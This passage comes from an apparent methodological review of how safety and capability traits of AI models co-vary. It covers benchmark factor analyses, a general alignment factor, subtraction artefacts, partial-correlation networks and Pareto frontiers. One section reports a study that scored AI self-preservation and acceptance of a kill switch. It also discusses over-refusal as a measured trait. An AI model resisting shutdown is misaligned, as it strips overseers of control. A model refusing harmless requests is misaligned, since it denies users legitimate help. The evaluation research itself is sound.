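A single safety dimension is clearly not enough, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. Parallel analysis keeps three factors in one version and two in another, and RMSEA doesn't reach a close fit with any number of factors. The researchers also fitted a model directly to the answers, without first calculating a level for each benchmark. One criterion that penalises complexity preferred two dimensions, while predictions for models left out of the fitting kept improving up to four, though the fourth added little. They conclude that at least two dimensions are robust and use three to describe the results:

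| Factor | Benchmarks | How they are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

The factors coincide with how the benchmarks are scored. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored using set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly measure how models word their refusals. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd name for the factor it shares with TruthfulQA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names only summarise the loadings. Each of these two factors is based on just two benchmarks, so both need further tests, scored in other ways, before anyone relies on them.

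The evidence for strictness is stronger. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal, have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with those two range from -0.67 to -0.77. A judge that mistook cautious answers for refusals would make these correlations more negative, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain values this strong. The models in this panel seem to differ more in their threshold for refusing than in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

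An average safety score would hide this conflict. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal and only one tests over-refusal, so a model could also raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench makes the combined score more consistent, but it measures strictness rather than safety, since a model that refused everything would rank first. The reversal raises the average correlation among the three benchmarks from -0.18 to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen questions then reproduce the models' ranking on the combined score almost perfectly.

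The strictness and truthfulness factors have a correlation of only 0.01, but AHB, which presents harmful requests in unusual literary styles, has a correlation of -0.56 with TruthfulQA. Scores on two tests can therefore move in opposite directions even when their factors appear unrelated. The eight benchmarks include no capability tests, so the analysis doesn't show how much of any factor reflects general ability.

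### A single alignment factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached a very different conclusion. They tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation, privacy and acceptance of human control. Many scenarios apply pressure over several turns. In one, a user asks for help polishing a business plan that loses $90 on every customer, then cites past success as a founder when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

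About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for only 7.8%. Parallel analysis kept one component, which Petrova and Burden call a general alignment factor and compare to general intelligence in people.

The choice of tests is the clearest reason why no conflict appeared between refusal and over-refusal. None of the 37 behaviours is over-refusal. Only answers that are both appropriate and helpful get the top mark, so needless refusals could lower a score, but the same score also rewards necessary refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one strong dimension in models' answers to a single benchmark of harmful requests, with a first eigenvalue 7.37 times the second, but a benchmark that contains only harmful requests can't separate a strict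 model from one that recognises harm well.

The studies also tested different models. Petrova and Burden chose widely used models from nine providers, and closed models averaged 4.05 against 3.41 for open ones. If some developers invest more in every kind of alignment, scores for all the behaviours will rise together. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain their factor. The larger panel of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues includes models with as few as a billion parameters and role-play models made by hobbyists, so its models probably vary more in strictness.

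General capability explains part of the alignment factor but probably not all of it. Across 19 of the models, the factor correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If capability affects the behaviours only through this factor, holding capability fixed would reduce the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to roughly 0.36.

The judge could also have made the behaviours look more alike. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and found that when a model gave several sub-scores in one call, a general impression influenced them all, which psychologists call a halo. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved this effect. The study found no credible evidence that the halo was larger in the models than in trained human raters. Petrova and Burden's judge rated one scenario at a time,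 which should help, but a judge biased towards a particular tone would still give higher scores to the same models in every scenario.

Petrova and Burden checked whether Claude favoured Claude models when judging. On about 450 conversations, judge models from OpenAI and Google broadly agreed with Claude and rated Claude models higher than others by similar margins. This makes it unlikely that Claude simply preferred its own family, but doesn't rule out a preference shared by all three judges. Human raters also agreed well with Claude's scores, but they and Claude rarely cited the same failures to justify their scores, as one would expect if an overall impression influenced the scoring.

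Finally, 24 models are too few to rule out smaller dimensions. The first eigenvalue was 22.28 out of a total of 37, far above the 5.34 that random data rarely exceed. That left less than 15 for all the other components, but the threshold for a second dimension came from random data, where about 32 would remain. A real but smaller dimension could therefore miss the threshold. Small panels may not support even one factor, as in the audit *Safety, or Just Capability?*, where a rank-based analysis of 18 models kept none.

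One behaviour, self-preservation, had a negative loading, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with the rest of alignment. But the loading was only -0.113, and with 24 models a correlation must be beyond about ±0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The direction of the conflict is also unclear. Petrova and Burden write that models high on the general factor are less inclined to preserve themselves, but models that accept a kill switch get a 5 under their scoring guide. On that scale, a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models are slightly more inclined to preserve themselves.

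The two studies are compatible. More honest models may also manipulate less and protect privacy better, while models that refuse more harmful requests still tend to refuse more harmless ones. Running an over-refusal test on Petrova and Burden's 24 models would be an easy way to check whether both patterns hold. Using a different judge for each group of behaviours would show how much of the general factor comes from the judging.

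### General capability and "Claudiness"

Capability benchmarks also usually have one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after this dimension. The first principal component captured about half the variance in its data, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second had weights of both signs:

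| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | -0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | -0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | -0.35 |

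The writer first described this component as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

This doesn't show that skill as an agent comes at the expense of mathematics. In principal component analysis, if you multiply each benchmark's weight on the first component by its weight on the second, the products must add up to zero. When the first component's weights are all positive, some of the second's must therefore be negative, whether or not the abilities conflict. The second component was also only borderline in parallel analysis, and many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using scores from similar models.

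Epoch AI instead uses the result to ask why abilities rise together. Its "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Its "contingent" explanation is that abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. If that is right, developers have to fund each ability separately, and spending more of a fixed budget on one leaves less for the others, even though their scores are positively correlated.

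The choice of models also affects how strong the general dimension looks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across its benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise such correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Among models released within a few months of each other, the general dimension may be weaker and the other dimensions easier to see.

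Researchers can find more dimensions if they look for them, but the number depends on their methods. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in their 44 tasks, including reading long documents and social and ethical judgement. One of their criteria was to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1. This is lenient, because with 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, chance alone would produce more than a dozen such factors.

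The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes models and groups of people by four skills, including scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent. Only 6% of the score table was filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones. They also required every loading to be positive, which makes sense for describing skills but rules out a factor that raises some scores and lowers others.

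### The subtraction trap

A simpler way to remove general ability is to subtract each model's average score from its individual scores and correlate what is left. This produces negative correlations even when the traits don't conflict, because each model's remainders add up to zero, so a higher remainder on one test must be offset by lower ones on others. For *k* unrelated tests with equal variances, every pair of remainders has a correlation of -1/(*k* - 1), which is -0.25 for five tests. The result is the same if every pair of tests starts with a correlation of 0.9. In *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) point out that whenever scores must add up to a constant and have equal variances, their average correlation is -1/(*k* - 1), whatever the true relationships are. They add that such scores also produce false components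 on which some traits load positively and others negatively.

Testing more models makes these spurious conflicts more likely to be statistically significant. With 134 models, any correlation below about -0.17 is significant at the 5% level, so an analyst who subtracted each model's average across five unrelated tests would probably report that nearly every pair of tests conflicts. The spurious correlation weakens as the number of tests grows, to -0.14 for eight tests and -0.03 for 37.

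Unequal variances create other false patterns. If three unrelated tests have standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, subtracting their average gives the first test a correlation of -0.82 with each of the others, and gives those two a correlation of +0.36 with each other. Standardising the scores first prevents this, but not the negative correlation that subtracting the average forces.

Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, used invented data to show how badly subtraction can distort individual scores. He gave ten people standardised scores on three attributes and the same score of 50 on a fourth. After he adjusted each person's scores to add up to the same total, the fourth attribute varied more than any other, and people who did well on the other three seemed to have less of it. Similarly, if every model in a panel refused all harmful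 requests, subtracting each model's average would make the most capable models look the least safe.

Clemans's adjustment also reversed the order of two people on the first attribute. Their original scores were 58 and 50, but their adjusted scores were 23.5 and 29.2, because the person who scored 58 had done even better on two of the other attributes. Adjusted scores can show what a model is relatively good at, but not which of two models is safer.

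Leaving each test out of its own average doesn't help. Subtracting the average of the other four tests just multiplies every remainder by 1.25, so the correlation is still -0.25. Using the first principal component of the same tests causes a similar problem, because it is also a weighted average of their scores.

The capability score should come from tests outside the set being analyzed, such as mathematics and coding benchmarks when the set consists of safety tests. The analyst should control for this score with a partial correlation rather than subtract it from the other scores. If the capability score and two test scores are all uncorrelated and have equal variances, subtracting the capability score from both test scores gives the differences a false correlation of +0.5, because both include the same subtracted score. A partial correlation would correctly give zero.

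In the six-test example, the average of mathematics and coding can serve as the outside score. It has a correlation of 0.64 with both Refusal A and Harmless A. Holding it fixed changes the correlation between those two tests from +0.13 to -0.48, which reveals the conflict. With a perfect measure of the general factor, it would be -0.71. The outside score's imperfections make the trade-off look weaker than it is here, whereas subtracting an average can make a trade-off appear where none exists.

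## Drawing and reading a network of traits

Holding one capability score fixed may not be enough to detect trade-offs, because safety traits can also affect each other. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests could change its truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal together. Garland and colleagues argue that trade-offs in animals occur as networks, in which a conflict between two traits can depend on the outcome of an earlier one. They consider looking for a negative correlation between two traits generally inadequate when more than two interact.

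Cresswell (2025) makes a similar case for AI in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. The paper reviews fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to signal uncertainty, mostly in models that sort data into classes. For each of the ten pairs of these traits, Cresswell found published examples in which improving either trait harmed the other. For instance, a common way to protect privacy limits how much any one training example can change the model, which makes the model less accurate for groups that are rare in the data. Fairness training that gives these groups more weight makes the model memorise their data, which attackers can then extract more easily.

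Developers who fix one property at a time may therefore undo their earlier work, and Cresswell wants them to measure every property after each change. The review was designed to find harmful interactions, so it can't show how common they are compared with helpful ones. Nearly all its examples also involve only two properties. But the review still gives a good reason to measure many traits on the same models, and a partial-correlation network is one way to analyse the results.

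### From a table of scores to a network

In a partial-correlation network, each trait is a node. An edge joins two traits if they are still correlated when all the other traits in the network are held fixed, and the weight of the edge is that partial correlation. Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, explain how to calculate every edge at once. The analyst puts the variances and covariances of the traits into a matrix Σ and inverts it. If *κ* stands for the entries of the inverse, the edge between traits *i* and *j* is

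$$K = \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad r_{ij \cdot \text{rest}} = -\frac{\kappa_{ij}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{ii}\,\kappa_{jj}}}$$

Predicting each trait from all the others by regression gives the same edges. Two traits without an edge between them can still be correlated. For example, if truthfulness is related to knowledge, and knowledge to mathematics, then truthfulness and mathematics will usually be correlated even if nothing else connects them. The network would show this as a chain of two edges.

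### A trade-off among five traits

Take the five traits from the earlier example, which share a fixed budget and all rise with a general level *G*. Real tests are noisy, so add independent noise with a variance of 0.25 to each score:

$$X_i = G + T_i + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(X_i) = 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$$

Every pair of traits has an ordinary correlation of 0.75/2.25, or +0.33. Inverting the five-by-five matrix gives 0.571 on the diagonal and -0.095 everywhere else, so each edge is 0.095/0.571, or +0.17. All ten edges are positive, so the network shows no sign of a conflict.

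If we add *G* as a sixth node, the new inverse has 1.333 on the diagonal for each trait and 0.667 for each pair of traits, so the edge between any two traits is -0.667/1.333, or -0.50.

In the rival explanation, there is no trade-off. Each score is the sum of a common factor with a variance of 0.75 and an independent part, including noise, with a variance of 1.5. For any pair of traits, the two explanations give:

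| Held fixed | With a trade-off | Without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| The other three traits | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| *G*, or the common factor | -0.20 | 0 |
| *G*, or the common factor, and the other three traits | -0.50 | 0 |

A network that omits the shared cause can completely fail to show the trade-off. In this example, the network would have shown negative edges only if the variance of *G* had been below 0.25, a quarter of the variance in how the models divide their budgets.

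Once *G* is in the network, holding the other traits fixed makes the conflict easier to see. If *G* and three of the traits are known, a gain in the fourth has to come mainly from the fifth. A trade-off among many traits leaves only a weak correlation between any two, and holding the others fixed partly solves this problem. With eleven traits and the same noise, holding only *G* fixed gives each pair a correlation of -0.08, which takes about 1,200 models to detect with 80% power. Holding the other nine traits fixed as well strengthens the correlation to -0.29, which takes only about 100 models.

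But these numbers assume a perfect measure of *G*. If the analyst has only a stand-in for it, the five-trait network quickly loses its negative edges:

| Correlation of the stand-in with the true factor | Edge with a trade-off | Edge without a trade-off | Models needed to detect the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.50 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.99 | -0.40 | +0.01 | 52 |
| 0.95 | -0.17 | +0.04 | about 270 |
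| 0.90 | -0.05 | +0.07 | about 3,500 |

An average of many capability benchmarks may measure general ability precisely and still be a poor proxy for *G*, which includes anything that raises all five traits together. For safety traits, that could be the skill of the developer's safety team, which no capability benchmark measures.

### Estimating edges from a small panel

A network of ten traits has 45 possible edges, and a network of twenty has 190. If there are at least as many traits as models, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Even with more models than traits, chance gives unrelated traits small partial correlations, so the network would have an edge between every pair of traits.

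Analysts often deal with this by using the graphical lasso, for which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, developed a fast algorithm. It chooses the matrix *K* that maximises

$$\log\det K - \operatorname{tr}(SK) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} |\kappa_{ij}|$$

where *S* is the covariance matrix of the observed scores. The first two terms measure how well *K* fits the scores, and the last is a penalty on edges. Raising *λ* shrinks the edges overall and sets more of them to exactly zero.

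To choose *λ*, the analyst fits a series of networks and keeps the one with the lowest value of the extended Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{EBIC} = -2L + E\log N + 4\gamma E \log P$$

*L* is the log-likelihood, which measures fit. *E* is the number of edges, *N* the number of models and *P* the number of nodes. The analyst sets *γ*, usually between 0 and 0.5, and higher values favour fewer edges.

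The 2024 study by Ren and colleagues included 26 chat models. With that many models, six nodes and *γ* at 0.5, each edge adds about 6.8 to the criterion. Ignoring shrinkage, an edge must be stronger than about ±0.48 to be worth including. The edge of -0.50 would barely be kept, and the edge of -0.17 from the weaker stand-in would be dropped. With 100 models, the threshold falls to about ±0.28.

A missing edge is not evidence that two traits are unrelated. Epskamp and Fried estimated a network of 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 221 people and got 87 edges. With the same settings and only 50 of those people, they got none. To show that two traits are nearly unrelated, an evaluator needs an unpenalized estimate with a narrow confidence interval. With four other nodes held fixed, it takes about 100 models to show that a partial correlation lies within 0.2 of zero, even if the estimate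 is exactly zero.

The penalty also makes strong edges look weaker than they are. In *Adaptive Regularization via Extreme Value Distributions for Gaussian Graphical Models*, Christensen, Choi and colleagues (2026) developed penalties that mostly spare strong edges. At sample sizes typical in psychology, they found that the choice of method alone determined which variables looked most central. They also cite Huth and colleagues' reanalysis of 293 psychological datasets, in which fewer than a fifth of the edges had strong support. Edges estimated from a few dozen AI models are unlikely to be better supported.

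Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2016), in *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy*, recommend checking every network with a bootstrap. For a panel of AI models, the analyst randomly draws as many models as the panel contains, with replacement, and estimates the network again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of an edge's weights form its confidence interval. If the panel includes several models from one family, the analyst should draw whole families, as Desai and colleagues did.

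In data on 359 women and 17 symptoms, Epskamp and colleagues found 78 edges, but the bootstrap intervals were so wide that only the three strongest edges were clearly stronger than all the others. They advise against using these intervals to test whether an edge is zero, because the lasso has already selected which edges to keep. For a suspected trade-off, it is also useful to report how often the edge was negative, positive or absent across the bootstrap samples.

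Rankings of nodes are even less reliable. Epskamp and colleagues simulated data for 500 people from a network of eight equally important nodes, but some nodes looked much more important than others in the estimated network. A claim that honesty, say, is the "most central" safety trait would need its own stability check.

### Edges that mislead

A stable negative edge can still be false. This happens when the network includes a common effect, meaning something that two of the traits both influence. Suppose ability and truthfulness are unrelated, and users' ratings of a model are the sum of its ability, its truthfulness and some noise, each with a variance of 1. Ability and truthfulness each have a correlation of 0.577 with the rating. Holding the rating fixed gives them a partial correlation of

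$$\frac{0 - 0.577^2}{1 - 0.577^2} = -0.50$$

If a model has a high rating but isn't very capable, it is probably truthful. This follows from how the rating works, not from a conflict between the traits. Selecting models for the panel by total score can produce the same pattern.

Adding *G* to the five-trait network revealed a real conflict, but adding a rating to this one creates a false conflict with exactly the same weight. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the formula alone, and has to know that general ability influences the test scores, while ratings and overall safety indexes are results of the traits and should stay out of the network.

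Negative edges are still informative. As Epskamp and Fried point out, a single common cause that raises every score produces no negative edges. A negative edge that is too stable to be chance must therefore have another explanation, which could be a trade-off, a common effect or a second factor.

Near-duplicate tests cause the opposite problem by splitting one strong edge into several weak ones. In a network of the six invented tests from the last section, four negative edges connect the two tests of refusing harmful requests to the two tests of answering harmless ones, and the strongest is only -0.22. Averaging each pair into one node leaves a single edge of -0.53, which the lasso would be much more likely to keep.

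The same thing happens with real benchmarks. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at -0.77 and -0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. In a network of only these three benchmarks, the edge to OR-Bench-Hard is -0.51 from HarmBench and +0.05 from SORRY-Bench. The average of the two refusal benchmarks, however, correlates at -0.74 with OR-Bench-Hard. It would be wrong to conclude from the edges that only one kind of refusal conflicts with answering harmless requests.

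Adding a node for the mechanism behind a trade-off can also remove the edge between the traits that the mechanism affects. In the simulated animals of Garland and colleagues, for example, adding muscle type would remove the edge between speed and endurance. The trade-off would then appear as a positive edge from muscle type to speed and a negative edge to endurance. An evaluator should therefore look for paths with one negative edge as well as direct negative edges.

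Edges have no direction, so a negative edge between refusal and truthfulness could mean that training for refusal makes models less truthful, that training for truthfulness makes them refuse less, or that something outside the network affects both. Each edge has only one weight, so a network can't show a conflict that exists only in weak models. Cresswell's argument against studying pairs in isolation applies here too, because a network accounts for the other traits but still describes relationships between two traits at a time.

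Missing scores can produce incorrect edges. If the analyst calculates each correlation from only the models with scores on both tests, the correlations may not form a valid matrix. Epskamp and Fried list the warning signs: a dense network, many unexpected negative edges and partial correlations above 0.8. They advise against interpreting such a network.

### Networks that researchers have built with AI models

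No published partial-correlation network appears to include both capability and safety traits measured across a panel of AI models. The closest studies either cover capability alone or use AI models to simulate people.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analysed scores from the Hugging Face leaderboard of open models. It fitted a single factor to all the benchmarks, then added five links between pairs whose scores were still correlated. These links are similar to edges with *G* held fixed. One joined mathematics to a test of following instructions, possibly because both require models to handle technical notation. Another joined expert-level science questions to reasoning about long stories, which the paper describes as puzzling. The analysis added whichever links most improved the fit, so it would be useful to check them on a second set of models.

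Kearns held model size fixed instead, which lowered the average rank correlation among the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark from 0.64 to 0.48. Size isn't the only thing that makes these scores rise together, so a network that included size but no other measure of *G* could still hide a trade-off.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used partial rank correlations to study whether models that differ more are less likely to fail together. It compared pairs of models, controlling for both their level of capability and the gap between them. Because each model appears in many pairs, the bootstrap resampled models rather than pairs.

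In other studies, the nodes are psychological traits and the cases are simulated people. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, had five language models fill in a 44-question survey about learning, then drew networks of traits such as self-efficacy and test anxiety. Gemini 2 Flash came closest to what theory and earlier research with people predict. Such a network describes how a language model relates students' traits to each other, but not how traits are related across language models.

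Having one model play many characters would take less work than testing many models, but the resulting correlations can be too strong. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared correlations between psychological scales in simulated and real people. Larger models reproduced the human pattern more closely but also exaggerated it. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations were about 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong as in people, even after a correction for noise in the human scores.

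In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how personality prompts changed both capability and safety in five models, but they did not estimate a network of traits.

Data for a first attempt may already exist. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on benchmarks under four capability headings and seven safety headings. Treating each heading as a node would give an eleven-node network. With *γ* at 0.5, only edges beyond about ±0.39 would be detectable. Some of the safety headings would first need to be split because their benchmarks give conflicting results.

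### Writing down the expected network

A statistical network summarises test scores, unlike a nomological network, which sets out before testing how traits are expected to relate. Some traits may be expected to be unrelated, such as reasoning and emotional intelligence in Freiesleben's example.

An evaluator studying safety traits might write down these predictions for models with the same general capability:

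| Traits | Expected partial correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and over-refusal | Positive | A stricter cut-off raises both |
| Truthfulness and sycophancy | Negative | Agreeing with a mistaken user means saying something false |
| Refusal and truthfulness | Near zero | No known mechanism connects them |

The evaluator should also note which variables probably cause the others and which probably result from them, since this determines what belongs in the statistical network.

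If there is a strong negative edge between refusal and truthfulness, the tests may be poor, the theory may be wrong, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design in machine learning is still immature. That is sensible, but it could hide a trade-off, because an evaluator who expects no conflict might keep replacing tests until the negative edge disappears. To prevent this, the evaluator can decide in advance what checks a test must pass, and apply them just as strictly to tests that give the expected result.

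## Looking for the limit on doing well at both

Correlations, factors and networks describe how traits are related on average across a panel of models, but a trade-off may affect only the best models. A weak model can be poor at both coding and resisting jailbreaks, and its developer can improve both. The developer has to choose between them only when no remaining change would improve both. If most of the panel is weak, the correlation between the two traits can be positive even when the strongest models face a strict trade-off.

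### Finding the frontier

An evaluator can look for such a limit by studying the models that do best on some combination of traits. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every trait and better on at least one. The frontier, which engineers call the Pareto front, is the set of models that no other model in the panel dominates. Here are eight invented models, with higher scores better on both traits:

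| Model | Coding | Jailbreak resistance | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | No |
| B | 30 | 40 | No |
| C | 40 | 35 | No |
| D | 50 | 55 | No |
| E | 55 | 85 | Yes |
| F | 60 | 50 | No |
| G | 70 | 75 | Yes |
| H | 80 | 60 | Yes |

You can find the frontier by hand by starting with the best model at coding and working up the table, keeping each model that resists jailbreaks better than every model already checked. H stays because it comes first, and G stays because it scores 75 on jailbreak resistance to H's 60. F drops out because G and H are both better than it on both traits. E stays with 85, and the remaining models drop out because no model below E in coding resists jailbreaks better than E does.

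Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the traits is 0.76. Across the three on the frontier it is -1.

Uri Alon's textbook chapter *Multi-objective optimality in biology* explains the idea with cars. An engineer crosses out every design that another design beats on both acceleration and fuel economy. A family car and a sports car may both remain, and the choice between them depends on what the buyer wants.

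The frontier becomes much less useful as the number of traits grows, because a model needs only one unusual strength, or an unusual combination of them, to avoid being dominated. If *n* models have unrelated scores on *k* traits, the average number on the frontier is

$$F_1(n) = 1, \qquad F_k(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_{k-1}(i)}{i}$$

For a panel of 50 models, this gives:

| Traits | Average number of models on the frontier |
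|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 48.2 |

Real scores tend to rise together, so a real frontier will usually be smaller than this. But adding a trait never removes a model from the frontier unless models tie, so a developer can get almost any model onto it by adding enough benchmarks. Before looking at the scores, an evaluator should pick two or three traits that are likely to conflict.

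### Specialists and the designs between them

Biologists often can't measure how well an animal performs each task, but they can measure its body. In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (2012), Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues worked out what a trade-off between tasks should look like in such measurements. They showed that if each task has a single best design and performance falls with distance from it, the best compromises between two tasks lie on the straight line between their best designs.

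Suppose the best design for one task is at (0, 0) and the best design for the other is at (10, 0), where the coordinates might be the length and depth of a beak. An animal at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first and 6.7 from the second. An animal at (4, 0), on the line between them, is 4 units from the first and 6 from the second, so it does better at both tasks. For every other design off the line, some design on the line is likewise closer to both.

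For any number of tasks, the best compromises are weighted averages of the specialist designs *A*ᵢ:

$$T = \sum_i \theta_i A_i, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

Three tasks give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. Animals near a corner should be specialists, and those in the middle should be generalists. For example, Darwin's finches form a rough triangle when plotted by five body measurements, and the species near its corners specialise in large seeds, small seeds, and pollen and insects from cactuses.

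Rodent species fall along a line when biologists plot the relative sizes of their molars, with plant eaters at one end, meat eaters at the other and omnivores between them. When researchers interfered with the development of rodent teeth, most of the resulting teeth stayed near the line, but some were far from it. Rodents can therefore grow teeth that fall off the line, even though such teeth are absent in nature.

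The shape also depends on the assumptions. In *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013) let the importance of each trait vary between tasks. The edges then curved, usually only mildly. But when the data lacked some relevant traits, the remaining ones could form shapes that were hard to interpret.

This result doesn't apply directly to a table of benchmark scores, because those scores measure performance and the lines and triangles appear in measurements of design. To test it on AI agents, an evaluator would need to measure how they work, such as how often they ask for permission and how many checks they make before changing a file, and score them separately on two tasks, perhaps finishing work quickly and avoiding damage. If the theory holds, the agents' working habits should fall along a line, with the fastest agents at one end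 and the least destructive at the other. Performance on each task should worsen steadily with distance from the end where agents do it best.

The theory also assumes that selection has removed the worse designs. Competition may do this among leading commercial models, but a panel with old models and hobbyists' experiments will include many designs that nobody would choose today.

Family resemblance is a more serious problem. In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021), Sun and Zhang simulated species whose traits drifted at random along a family tree, without selection. ParTI, the program biologists use to find these shapes, reported a statistically significant shape in 75 of 100 simulated datasets. It reported none when all the species were equally related to one another. In 72 of the 75 false cases, every corner also had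 distinctive features that a biologist could easily have mistaken for signs of specialisation.

Alon's research group replied in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021). ParTI tests a triangle by comparing it with triangles fitted to shuffled data, and it originally shuffled the data as if species were independent. The group introduced a stricter test that swaps traits only between the closest relatives. The false triangles from simulated drift failed this test, but two published triangles passed, one for the shells of extinct ammonites and one for the size and lifespan of mammals. An evaluator of AI models could similarly swap measurements only among versions of the same base model.

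The ammonites offer better evidence than any shuffling test. Mass extinctions twice left only a few groups alive, and each time their descendants filled essentially the same triangle again. Comparable evidence for AI would be several developers independently arriving at the same range of designs.

### Why a falling edge proves little

A frontier for two traits always slopes downward. If one model on the frontier is better at coding than another, it must be worse at resisting jailbreaks. Otherwise it would dominate the other model, which would then not be on the frontier. The correlation of -1 among models E, G and H is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

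*Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?*, a 2011 Oikos blog post that credits the argument to Nick Rowe, uses a shotgun blast as an analogy. The pellets hit a target at random, so a hole's height is unrelated to how far right it is, yet the upper-right edge of the holes almost always slopes down to the right. Natural selection keeps only the fittest organisms, so it can produce a negative correlation between traits that don't constrain each other. Keeping only the top models on a leaderboard can do the same.

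An evaluator can answer this objection by checking whether the upper-right corner is emptier than expected by chance. The evaluator keeps the coding scores fixed, shuffles the resistance scores among the models many times, and counts how often the corner is at least as empty as in the original panel. In the invented panel, Model G is second-best on both traits. Only 46% of the shuffled panels have a model in the top two on both, so the invented panel's corner is, if anything, fuller than usual.

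In a larger panel, finding no models that do well at both can be convincing evidence of a trade-off. If coding skill and jailbreak resistance were unrelated, there would be only a 0.14% chance that none of the 15 best coders among 50 models were also among the 15 most resistant to jailbreaks. For the top ten instead of the top 15, the chance is 8%. The evaluator has to choose the cut-off in advance, since trying several and reporting the strongest result would exaggerate the evidence.

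Shuffling the whole panel also breaks any link that general capability creates between the two scores. If capable models tend to do well on both, the corner where both scores are high will look full even when a trade-off limits the best models. Shuffling only among models with similar capability or training budgets keeps that link and makes it easier to see whether high scores on both traits are rarer than expected.

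Another check is whether new models move the frontier outward. A new model with 75 for coding and 80 for resistance would dominate G, which would show that G had not reached a fixed limit. But the frontier sometimes moves by chance. If scores were random and developers made no progress, a ninth model would still have a 31% chance of joining it.

A new model that moves the frontier outward doesn't rule out a trade-off, because it may have had a larger budget or a better training method. A frontier that stayed in place for years while developers kept raising the record on each trait separately would be much better evidence of a limit.

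### Measuring both sides of a boundary

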